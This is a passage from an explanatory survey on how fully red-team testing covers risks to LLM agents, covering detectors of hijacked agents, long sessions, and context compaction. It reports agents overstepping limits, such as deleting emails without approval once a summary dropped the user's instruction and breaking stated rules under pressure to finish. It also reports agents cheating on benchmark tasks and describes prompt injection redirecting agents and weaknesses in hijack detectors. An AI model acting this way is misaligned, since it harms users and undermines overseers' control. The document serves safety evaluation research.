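Training raised the attack success rate in every group. The gain was 18.7% for agents with only new tools, although the paper elsewhere gives it as over 20% in all groups. The trained model did worse than DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model it had learned from, only in that group. The test used 384 cases, or about 96 per group if evenly divided, so small differences between groups mean little. The skill carried over to new tools, but perhaps not completely.

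SIRAJ also shows that a set of tests can seem more varied because it is larger. Its generated tests produced an average of 28.4 distinct tool sequences for each agent and risk category, compared with 5.8 for an existing benchmark. But SIRAJ had 1,920 tests and the benchmark had 429, and with equal numbers of tests, SIRAJ's average fell to 6.6.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied software that examines recorded trajectories for signs that an attacker has taken control. They used 12,536 synthetic trajectories from five domains, with no tools in common between domains. For each test, they calculated how familiar the tools were:

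share of familiar calls = calls to tools seen in training ÷ all tool calls

Tool coverage in this sense is the share of calls in real use that go to tools the testers attacked. It differs from the share of available tools that an agent called. Because it gives frequently used tools more weight, it can hide a failure to test tools that are rarely used but dangerous. Suppose the testers attacked six office tools that account for 950 of 1,000 calls in real use (invented figures). Tool coverage is 95%, even though nobody has attacked the tools that share files and pay invoices.

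Abbasi and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hijacked trajectory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Withholding particular tasks, or the simulated users and companies in the stored data, made no clear difference. Withholding a whole domain, and all its tools, made a large difference to a detector that used the sequence of tool names:

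| Domain tested | Sequence detector, domain in training | Sequence detector, domain withheld | Behaviour detector, domain withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.916 | 0.639 | 0.808 |
| Banking | 0.915 | 0.736 | 0.854 |
| Web | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.896 |
| Email | 0.966 | 0.671 | 0.792 |
| Coding | 0.944 | 0.695 | 0.852 |

The behaviour detector ignored tool names and used features such as trajectory length. It scored about the same whether or not the domain had been in the training data, so it did better than the sequence detector in every withheld domain.

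To separate the effect of new tools from that of a new domain, the researchers hid a growing share of the tool names within familiar domains. As the share of familiar calls fell from 100% to zero, the sequence detector's score fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The ranking of the detectors changed when around 50% of calls were familiar. Much of the problem arose because the detector had not been trained to handle unknown tools. Hiding 20% of tool names at random during training kept the false alarm rate at 7% or below.

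The detectors did even worse on a different benchmark. The researchers trained them on the synthetic trajectories and tested them on 2,686 recorded runs from AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of calls were to familiar tools. Because runs of the same task can have similar results, the researchers calculated the uncertainty from 117 groups of related runs. All the trained detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One that read the full text scored 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, largely because AgentDojo's attacks reuse a few fixed phrases. A language model that checked each action against the user's request, with no training on either benchmark, scored 0.930.

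## How test length compares with the length of real use

Tests can cover many tools, sequences and environments and still be short. A deployed agent may work for hundreds of steps, and an instruction it followed at step 5 may have no effect by step 200.

### Counting trajectories and counting steps

Suppose none of the office assistant's 40 test trajectories exceeds 10 steps, where a step is one tool call. Its records of real use look like this (all figures for the assistant are invented):

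| Length of real trajectory | Share of trajectories | Average steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 steps | 60% | 5 | 15% |
| 11 to 50 steps | 30% | 25 | 37% |
| More than 50 steps | 10% | 100 | 49% |

The average real trajectory has 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.5 steps. The tests match 60% of real trajectories in length, but those trajectories contain only about 15% of the assistant's steps (3 of 20.5). The longest 10% of trajectories contain almost half.

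The 15% may be too low, because long trajectories also have a first ten steps. Including those gives 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 of 20.5 steps, or 34%. The higher figure is valid only if long tasks start much like short ones. An agent may behave differently when asked to reconcile a year of accounts than when asked to pay one invoice, even on the first call.

All these figures depend only on the longest test. Adding one 500-step test would raise them to nearly 100%, so a team should also report how many tests fall in each band. For the office assistant, the counts are 40, 0 and 0.

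Besides steps, length can be measured in tokens or elapsed time. Steps count the agent's opportunities to act. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, measure how much material might lead the model to overlook an instruction. Elapsed time matters when circumstances change during a task, for example if a user's approval expires. Time is a poor substitute for steps because an hour-long run may contain few decisions. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of Claude's tool calls but 92% of its total tool time.

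### How long deployed agents run

The most extensive data come from Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, who analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. A session can contain several user requests. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, publishes similar figures from a smaller collection of Claude Code and Codex sessions. The numbers of tool calls were:

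| Agent and unit | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, one request | 4 | 7.6 | 21 |
| Copilot, whole session | 13 | 43.6 | 111 |
| Claude Code and Codex, one request | 1 | 8.9 | 23 |
| Claude Code and Codex, whole session | 23 | 92.3 | 148 |

In both datasets, a few very long sessions pull the average far above the median. One in a hundred of the Claude Code and Codex sessions had at least 1,262 tool calls.

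Times vary just as widely. The median Copilot session lasted 4.2 minutes, but a tenth lasted about three hours or more, including time spent waiting for the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

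Session lengths for other kinds of agents are harder to find. Anthropic also studied tool calls made through its public API, about half of them outside software engineering, but it couldn't reliably link separate requests into sessions. The office assistant's testers would need their own records of session length.

Red-team benchmarks are much shorter than these sessions. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, calculated the average number of steps per task in four prompt-injection benchmarks:

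- InjecAgent: 1
- ASB: 1
- AgentDojo: 3.49
- AgentDyn, their own benchmark: 7.10

AgentDyn's tasks are about as long as Copilot's average response to one request, but only a sixth as long as the average Copilot session. The relevant comparison depends on the type of failure. A hostile email can redirect an agent within a single request, but only a long session can show whether an agent stops following a rule it was given an hour earlier.

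The gap may be larger when measured in tokens. According to SyFI TraceLab, the model reused 126,000 tokens of earlier material at the median step in Claude Code and 116,000 in Codex. A test with a few short emails contains far less text.

### Two models of failure

Let hₜ be the chance that an agent fails at step t if it hasn't failed before. The chance of at least one failure in n steps is:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

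Ten-step tests provide direct evidence only about h₁ to h₁₀. Any claim about longer trajectories rests on an assumption about the later values.

The simplest assumption is that an agent's risk of failure is the same at every step. If that risk is 0.1%, a 10-step trajectory fails about 1% of the time and a 500-step one about 39%. Under this assumption, short tests can estimate the per-step risk, because fifty 10-step trajectories provide as much evidence as one 500-step trajectory.

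However, many tests are needed. Suppose all 40 office tests ran for exactly 10 steps without a failure. Those 400 steps would rule out only failure rates above about 0.75% per step, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a 500-step trajectory would still fail about 98% of the time. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 steps without a failure, or 300 such tests.

Now suppose the risk is zero for the first 50 steps and 0.1% at each step after that. A 500-step trajectory fails about 36% of the time, nearly as often as before, but 10-step tests will never find a failure, no matter how many are run. The 40 office tests couldn't distinguish this case from one with constant risk, where they would still have a 67% chance of finding nothing. Forty 100-step trajectories would include 2,000 risky steps and have about an 86% chance of finding at least one failure.

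### Why failures might begin late

An agent may follow an early instruction less reliably as its history grows. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) cites evidence that models recall material from the middle of long inputs less well and can drift from standing instructions within a few turns. Small errors can also accumulate, and a series of minor changes can move an agent away from its original task. These effects would probably raise the risk gradually.

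Context compaction can raise it suddenly. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history nears that limit, the harness typically has a model summarise the history, discards the original and continues from the summary. If the user told the office assistant at the start not to pay anything without approval, and the summary omits this, the assistant no longer has the instruction.

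Short tests rarely trigger compaction. In the Copilot data, Liu and colleagues found that compaction occurred in 7.8% of sessions but affected 44% of all tokens. Tests without compaction therefore represent about 92% of sessions but only 56% of tokens.

### Benchmarks for lost instructions

At least two benchmarks have tested for lost safety instructions since the May 2026 review by Li and colleagues, which found none.

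*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduced ConstraintRot, which has nine tasks. Each sets a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then adds routine work until the harness compacts the history. The user then asks for something the rule forbids. None of the seven models broke a rule that was still in context. After compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs overall, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

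The violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. On five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where it didn't. Some of these runs included an attacker trying to get the rule removed. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models already tend to respect, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

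The headline rate of 30% reflects very short summaries. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the violation rate fell from 28% to 7%. On five tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's, so changing the summariser is another reason to rerun tests.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduced the second benchmark, ConPact. The paper begins with an inbox experiment that closely resembles the office assistant's work. The user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30.

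The comparison isn't perfect, because after compaction the user also sent a message such as "continue", which may have encouraged the agent to act. In a cleaner test with the same summaries and mailboxes, the user repeated the instruction, and the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore an important cause, but repeating it didn't prevent every deletion.

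In the full benchmark, the summarising methods kept only 17% of users' instructions on average. With GPT-5.4-mini, they kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of history and the summarising prompt. On one set of tool-use histories, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew to 100,000. Storing instructions separately and adding them back after each summary kept more than 90% of them in all three of the benchmark's main settings.

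### Repeated compaction in longer tasks

ConstraintRot and ConPact mostly use constructed histories. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that built up their own histories during long coding and research tasks. One benchmark asked agents to recreate a program under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule and the tenth about two.

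Some of that increase may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models compacted often, so they probably produced most of the later summaries. But a rule can also disappear permanently once a summary omits it, because each summary builds on the previous one.

Losing the rules didn't explain why agents started to cheat, because in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even lead agents to lose the rules, since an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to include it in a summary.

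They also studied 44 real coding sessions, which contained 269 user instructions. Summaries dropped 6% of requirements for what to build, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. The sample is small, and the study didn't measure whether the agents then broke the missing instructions. The difference does show why a task score can miss the problem. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

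### Experiments that changed the length

Evidence that length itself makes agents less safe is more mixed. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of 4 turns and then 10. In each turn, a simulated user pressed the agent to cross a safety boundary, and the agent made one tool call or gave a final answer.

| Type of scenario | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns |
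|---|---|---|
| Long, multi-step work (35) | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Gradual drift from the objective (35) | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| All other types (110) | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All scenarios (180) | 43.3% | 49.4% |

The overall increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is much smaller than a constant risk per turn would produce. If every scenario had the same risk per turn and used all its turns, a failure rate of 43.3% over 4 turns would become about 76% over 10. The increase may be smaller because some runs ended before the extra turns and because the scenarios most likely to fail had already failed. Even the longer tests allowed at most ten actions, so they provide little evidence about what happens after step 50.

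Chen tried to separate the effect of length from that of compaction. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. When a summary omitted the rule, the violation rate was 60%, and restoring the rule brought the rate back to zero. Chen concludes that this rules out a general effect of long histories. The experiment supports that conclusion only for short histories, because 5,900 tokens is about a twentieth of the number that the models in Claude Code and Codex reused at a typical step.

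Longer histories can also reduce how often an agent completes harmful tasks by making it less capable. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that performance fell by more than 50% on both harmless and harmful tasks at 100,000 tokens, while refusals changed inconsistently. This offers little reassurance about newer models, because GPT-5.4 showed no loss of task performance even after 16 or more compactions in Salle and colleagues' study.

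Differences between tasks can hide any effect of length. In *AgentDyn*, the GitHub and daily-life tasks have almost the same average length, 6.30 and 6.25 steps, but attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 18.9% of the time on the GitHub tasks and 69.5% on the daily-life tasks. The shopping tasks were the longest, at 9.30 steps, and had a success rate of 25.0%. An experiment that measures the effect of length has to keep the task and the attack the same while changing the length.

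The office testers could do this by loading recorded histories of 10, 50 and 100 steps, letting the harness compact them as usual, and then sending the same forbidden request. This would take much less compute than running every step again. But it could miss failures that develop from the agent's own earlier mistakes, so the testers would still need some full-length runs.

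## Counting failures by the safety rule needed to stop them

The same safety rule can prevent two failures that involve different tools, websites and trajectory lengths. Suppose the office assistant emails a report to the wrong Anna in one run and shares a file with the wrong Anna in another. A rule requiring it to ask the user whenever a contact search returns more than one match would prevent both. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure what a safety benchmark leaves out. Its method, SafeAudit, treats two failures as different only if stopping them takes different safety rules. A failure is rule-resistant if it persists under all the rules that the benchmark's own cases call for.

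*AIR* (2026), a study of safety rules for agents, gives some support to counting failures by rule. One rule usually worked for a cluster of similar risky tasks, and a different pattern of risk usually needed another rule. The researchers needed only 25 rules for 750 coding tasks.

### Why varied tools and environments may not be enough

Chen and colleagues argue that benchmark designers focus on varying tools and environments, while many failures depend on details of the user's request. With the same tools, an agent may ask for confirmation in one scenario but act unsafely in another because two contacts match or two instructions conflict. They add that a language model asked directly for test cases tends to produce obvious ones.

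In the case study, a user wants the agent to reply to an invoice email and include the payment link from that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from another thread, which may be malicious. Measures based on tools or pairs of calls could easily miss this failure because the agent uses suitable tools in a normal order.

### How SafeAudit works

SafeAudit first gives a language model the agent's tools and some sample workflows, and has it generate 25 failure patterns. Each pattern has a user goal, a chain of tool calls and a point where something goes wrong, such as an outdated value. The model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete tests, 500 in total, varying the user's job, the business context and how much the user leaves to the agent's judgement. In one example used to guide the model, a user asks an agent to forward financial results to "the billing head".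 The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the confidential documents to the contractor.

Separately, a language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a rule, beginning with MUST or MUST NOT, to prevent the failure. The rules have to be fairly specific, because general ones such as "MUST verify all data" didn't work.

Many of the rules overlap, so SafeAudit keeps a small set by greedy selection. It chooses the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, then the rule that makes the most of the remaining cases safe, and so on. Suppose the office assistant fails ten benchmark cases (all figures for the assistant are invented). Rule A stops five, rule B stops four and rule C stops three, but A also stops two of B's four. The testers choose A first. Of the five remaining failures, C stops three and B stops two, so they choose C next and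 then B. Finally, a person removes any rules that repeat each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, this process left 7 to 20 rules per environment.

SafeAudit then adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, rerunning the generated tests after each addition. Another language model, the judge, labels each trajectory safe or unsafe. A test drops out as soon as the judge labels it safe, and any test that is still unsafe after the last rule counts as uncovered:

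uncovered rate = generated tests still unsafe after all the rules ÷ all generated tests

Suppose 240 of the office assistant's 500 generated tests are unsafe at first and 110 remain unsafe after all the rules are applied. The uncovered rate is 110 ÷ 500, or 22%. A higher rate suggests a less complete benchmark.

The paper's text suggests that the rules accumulate, but its pseudocode adds each rule on its own to the original instructions. Under the pseudocode, a failure that takes two rules together to stop would count as uncovered even if the benchmark had supplied both.

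### Results on three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues audited four environments from each of three benchmarks. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers a broad range of everyday tasks, AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of real-world software services. The three main target models were small models from 2024, which were old by late 2026.

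The researchers compared SafeAudit with DirectGen, a single prompt asking for ways the agent could fail, and with an adapted version of SIRAJ, the automated red-teamer described earlier. Averaged over the four environments from each benchmark, the uncovered rates were:

| Benchmark | Target model | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 33% | 60% |
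| Agent-SafetyBench | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13% | 36% | 59% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| AgentHarm | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| AgentHarm | Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| ToolSafety | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| ToolSafety | Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 25% | 22% |

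SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, and SIRAJ had the highest in the other five. The abstract says SafeAudit found that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was not covered. Its rate exceeded 20% in 19 of the 36 combinations, none of them from AgentHarm.

Newer models did better, though none of the models tested is current. Across five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, the average uncovered rate was 9% for GPT-5, 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 39% for Qwen3-32B.

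The researchers also tested how the uncovered rate changes with the number of tests. In two environments, they evaluated the first 10 tests from a pool of 1,000, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as progress towards fuller coverage. But if every test had the same chance of being uncovered, the rate would stay about the same on average, and only the number of uncovered tests would grow. A rising rate means that later tests were uncovered more often, perhaps because of their order in the pool. A curve showing how many new rules the uncovered tests require would be better evidence of progress.

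The order of the rules could also affect the result, so the researchers repeated the GPT-4o-mini tests on Agent-SafetyBench with the rules shuffled. The standard deviation ranged from 5.2 to 8.8 percentage points across environments. They call this low, but the largest spread was in the travel environment, where SafeAudit led SIRAJ by only 5.4 points. If SafeAudit tries each rule on its own, as in the pseudocode, order shouldn't matter, and the spread must come from random variation between runs.

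A final check tested whether the rules stop agents from doing ordinary work. Each of the three main models attempted 25 harmless tasks in each of four environments, with and without the full set of rules. The rules lowered the success rate in all 12 comparisons, by one or two tasks each time and by 5 percentage points on average. The drop is modest, but every task had only one correct course of action, so the check doesn't show whether the rules make agents too hesitant when a request is ambiguous.

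### Why a test can survive every rule

SafeAudit defines a failure as new if stopping it takes a rule that the benchmark doesn't supply. But the experiment shows only that the existing rules didn't stop the failure, and the model may have ignored a rule that applied.

Zhang and colleagues found that warnings about ten types of failure did little for weaker models and helped stronger ones only modestly. Chen and colleagues partly address this problem by using greedy selection to keep rules that made the agent safe in benchmark cases. But an agent that follows a rule in one case may break it in another.

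More recent models also break rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the harness pressed the agent to finish, the models broke it in 43.6% of runs. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had already appeared in a tool result. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. The models broke rules stated by the user, which are closer to SafeAudit's, in only 4.7% of runs without the pressure to finish and 8.5% with it. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but ignored rules could plausibly account for much of GPT-5's 9% uncovered rate.

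The judge may also be wrong. SafeAudit uses the judge from Agent-SafetyBench, which Zhang and colleagues found to be 91.5% accurate on 200 trajectories from one model. *AgentAuditor* (2025) reports lower accuracy, between 76.5% and 85.1%, on five other sets with human labels. Other judges have erred in both directions. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge raised 112 false alarms and missed only two violations in one set of responses. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge missed 12 of 27 violations that exact checks on tool calls caught.

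Judge errors could make SafeAudit's uncovered rate too high or too low. A safe test counts as uncovered only if the judge wrongly labels it unsafe after every rule, which random errors would rarely cause but a consistent misreading could. An unsafe test, however, drops out after a single wrong "safe" label. If the judge had an independent 8.5% chance of making this mistake after each of the email environment's 12 rules, only 0.915¹² = 34% of the tests that always fail would remain at the end.

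Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4.1 as the judge. SafeAudit stayed ahead of DirectGen in all four environments they tried. For email, however, its uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, and its lead fell from 24.6 to 12.2 percentage points.

The generator also favours tests that are hard to stop. Its prompt includes "Maximize rule resistance" and an instruction to discard patterns that a simple rule would block. This helps find weaknesses, but it makes the 500 tests unrepresentative of possible failures. DirectGen's prompt has no such instruction, so part of SafeAudit's lead may come from this difference in prompts rather than from working through tool workflows.

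Even if all the surviving tests show real failures that no existing rule covers, many could show the same kind of failure. SafeAudit writes 20 tests from each pattern, so the office assistant's 110 surviving tests could come from as few as six of the 25 patterns. Chen and colleagues found that varying the number of patterns between 20 and 35 had little effect on the uncovered rate, but they don't report how many patterns the surviving tests came from.

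The main evidence of novelty comes from a separate analysis, in which a language model labels each case with the type of fault, the stage at which it occurs and the detail that separates the right action from the wrong one. A surviving test counts as new if no benchmark case has the same fault at the same stage, or if its deciding detail differs from those in all such cases. In most environments, more than half of the survivors were new. The rest resembled failures already in the benchmark, even though they had survived every rule. The introduction gives a much lower figure of about 11%, which may be a share of all generated tests, since half of a 22% uncovered rate is 11%. The researchers report no human check of these labels.

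Different rules also don't always mean different kinds of failure. The four AgentHarm environments contain 32 distinct harmful behaviours, each in four wordings, but SafeAudit kept 57 rules for them. Some behaviours may involve several failures, but some of the extra rules probably reflect differences in wording. *AIR* also found that rules written by a language model can be too specific or too abstract to work in other cases.

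A more direct test is to write new rules for the surviving tests and check whether they work. Suppose four new rules stop 80 of the office assistant's 110 surviving tests, and no rule stops the other 30. The 80 are good evidence that the benchmark missed about four kinds of failure. The other 30 may only show that the model doesn't follow its instructions. Testers could also have the harness enforce the rules, so that the model can't ignore them. Chen and colleagues suggest studying such controls in future work.

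### How the starting failure rate affects the result

The uncovered rate is the share of tests the agent fails without any rules, multiplied by the share of those failures that remain with the rules. For the office assistant, 48% of the tests are unsafe at first and 46% of those remain unsafe, which gives 22%. If another agent fails only 120 of the 500 tests at first and 110 of those failures remain, its uncovered rate is also 22%, even though the rules stopped only 8% of its failures, compared with 54% of the office assistant's. Chen and colleagues don't report how many tests were unsafe at the start, so readers can't separate the two factors in their results.

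The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the combined figure can be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' tests involving tools, Llama behaved safely in only 9.9% of cases, the lowest score of 16 models, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 40.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But its average uncovered rate on the same benchmark was 20%, a third of the rate for the other two. The benchmark is unlikely to be that much more complete for Llama. Without any rules, Llama completed only 56% to 72% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have failed SafeAudit's longer workflows before it could do any harm. A team that reports an uncovered rate should also report how many tests were unsafe at the start and how well the agent does ordinary work.

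## Combining the measures into a score or a published report

A team that has measured coverage in several ways may want one figure to give to managers or customers. *AgentAssay* combines tool, path, state and boundary coverage with model coverage, the share of the language models intended for the agent that the team has tested. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, which means multiplying them together and taking the fifth root:

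overall coverage = (C₁ × C₂ × C₃ × C₄ × C₅)^(1/5)

### How the formula behaves

The same method works with other measures. The office assistant's testers attempted 70% of their threat list, attacked 75% of the tools and saw an estimated 44% of the paths (all figures for the assistant are invented). The geometric mean is (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.44)^(1/3), or 61%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 63%.

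*AgentAssay* uses the geometric mean because it penalises imbalance. Figures of 95%, 90% and 4% also have an arithmetic mean of 63%, but their geometric mean is 32%. If any measure is zero, the overall score is zero. With five measures, the penalty for one low but nonzero figure can be mild. A team with 100% on four measures and 10% on the fifth would score 63%, slightly more than the office team.

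A weighted form of the score raises each measure to the power of its weight, with weights that add up to 1. If the office team gives tools a weight of one half and the other two measures a quarter each, the score is 65%. Giving paths the half instead lowers it to 56%.

The score is also less precise than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the assistant's path coverage ran from 18% to 75%. Even if the other two figures are exact, the overall score could be anywhere from 46% to 73%.

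### A rule for releases

*AgentAssay* uses the score to help decide whether a new version of an agent can go live. Each test scenario first gets a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, based on repeated runs. For example, if a scenario requires an 85% success rate and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The release rule then has three outcomes:

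- **Deploy:** every scenario passes and overall coverage is at or above a minimum set by the team.
- **Block:** at least one scenario fails.
- **Human review:** the results are inconclusive or coverage is below the minimum.

A release that fails a scenario and also has low coverage meets the conditions for both blocking and review. Blocking is the sensible reading.

Sending a release with low coverage to a reviewer is better than rejecting it automatically, because the reviewer can look at what the tests missed. But a small change in the score can determine whether the release is reviewed. Suppose the office team sets its minimum at 60%. As the earlier table of 41st trajectories showed, one more run could move path coverage to anywhere between 37% and 53%, which would put the overall score between 58% and 65%. If that run repeated a path seen twice before, the release would go to review,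 even though the testers had only added evidence.

### Two gaps with the same score

The office assistant's testers haven't attacked the tools that share files and pay invoices. If they had attacked those two and instead missed the ones that search files and read the calendar, tool coverage would still be six of eight, and the overall score would still be 61%. The arithmetic mean would also be the same in both cases.

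*AgentAssay*'s weights don't help here, because they apply to whole measures. To separate the two cases, the team has to weight the tools themselves. Suppose each reading tool has a weight of 1 and each acting tool has a higher one:

| Weight of each acting tool | Coverage if two reading tools are missing | Coverage if share file and pay invoice are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 83% | 67% |
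| 4 | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 95% | 55% |

Any weight above 1 ranks the two cases correctly, so people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on which gap is worse. Combining the measures again hides much of the difference. With a weight of 4, the overall scores are 65% and 57%.

### Where harm weights could come from

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, says that the risk of an agent's actions depends on factors such as their scope, whether they are reversible, and how much the agent decides for itself. It also distinguishes reading data from changing it. By these criteria, paying an invoice should clearly weigh more in a coverage score than reading a calendar, but the criteria don't determine how much more.

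OWASP's AIVSS-Agentic system rates the severity of vulnerabilities in agents numerically. Assessors score ten characteristics, such as autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The total raises the severity rating that the flaw would have in ordinary software. For tools, read-only access scores 0, a restricted mixture of reading and writing scores 0.5, and broad, high-authority access scores 1.

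Those scores would make poor coverage weights. The office assistant's mail-reading tools would get a weight of zero, even though hostile instructions enter through them. Most of the other characteristics describe the whole agent, so they would be the same for all eight tools. OWASP also warns against averaging its severity scores, because they rank flaws but don't measure how much they differ in severity. A weighted coverage figure has the same problem, since a weight of 4 makes one untested payment tool count exactly as much as four untested reading tools.

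Severity bands avoid some of this. The office team could report that it attacked all four reading tools and two of the four acting tools, and leave readers to decide how much the second figure matters. OWASP AI Exchange suggests criteria that could define such bands: how far the agent can act alone, and whether the effects persist across sessions, can spread to other agents, or are irreversible.

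Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average scores can hide rare failures with irreversible consequences, and recommends also reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. In their own study of 14 models, the Princeton researchers combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability figure, but left out safety, the fourth property they measured.

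### What happens when coverage becomes a target

A team under pressure to reach a number will tend to take the cheapest route to it. The office team could raise its score from 61% to 76% without running a single new attack:

| Change, added to those above it | Threats | Tools | Paths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 70% | 75% | 44% | 61% |
| Count any call to a tool, even without an attack | 70% | 88% | 44% | 65% |
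| Have the assistant share one harmless file | 70% | 100% | 42% | 66% |
| Merge repeated calls when comparing paths | 70% | 100% | 59% | 74% |
| Split one tested threat into three tested parts | 75% | 100% | 59% | 76% |

Each change is defensible on its own, and only the second requires running the agent. Merging categories can raise coverage, just as splitting them can. If the team combined an untested threat with a tested one in its original list, coverage would rise from 7 of 10 (70%) to 7 of 9 (78%).

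Automated testing can distort the choice of tests even when nobody is trying to inflate a score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that automation favours what a machine can easily score, which may not be what evaluators care about. For the office assistant, software can easily check whether a payment went to the wrong account. Judging whether an email misled a customer is harder, so a team trying to raise its coverage might postpone those tests.

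*AgentAssay* can also generate tests automatically for whichever measure is furthest below its target, as a proportion of that target. If the office team set the same target for all three measures, it would generate tests for paths, which have the lowest coverage at 44%. Those tests might explore unusual ways of searching mail and still not attack share file or pay invoice.

Still, a target can expose areas that testers would otherwise neglect. The office team might never notice the two missing tools if it didn't have to list them. A target also makes campaigns easier to compare. If the team uses the same threat list and counting rules for every release, a drop in the share of tools attacked from 75% to 50% shows that the latest campaign was narrower.

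Comparisons between organisations need more shared rules. In its advice on agents that cheat in evaluations, NIST (the US standards institute that includes CAISI) suggests standardising what agents are allowed to do in each benchmark and reviewing transcripts. Reviewing transcripts would also help with coverage. For example, a reviewer who read the transcript behind the third row of the table would see that nobody had attacked the file-sharing tool.

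A short list of required tests is probably a better target than an average. The office team could require at least one attack on every acting tool before any release, and have someone who doesn't run the tests set the counting rules in advance. Extra tests of the calendar couldn't make up for a missing test of payments. Testers could still meet the requirement with one weak attack on each tool, so the team would also need to set a minimum number of attempts and check their quality.

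### What red-team reports publish

CSET says that aggregate numbers, such as attack success rates, are a primary feature of most red-teaming reports. Its three examples are the red-teaming section of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), a March 2025 report from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and a report on a public challenge by the non-profit Humane Intelligence. CSET doesn't compare how fully the three describe their scenarios, attempts or exclusions, so its examples don't show that the reports lack this detail.

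The testing software encourages this style of reporting. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. Many produce summary statistics, which make comparisons easy but conceal differences between individual tests. More than half of the 18 used an AI system to judge the results. CSET found no tool that explicitly supported human scoring, and none whose documentation discussed how reliable the AI judgements were.

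Other reports from 2025 and 2026 provide more of what readers need to assess coverage. Dziemian and colleagues reported how many scenarios and attempts their prompt-injection competition included. Saban listed his sites, tasks and attacks, as well as the task he excluded. The SingGuard team explained which threats its taxonomy left out.

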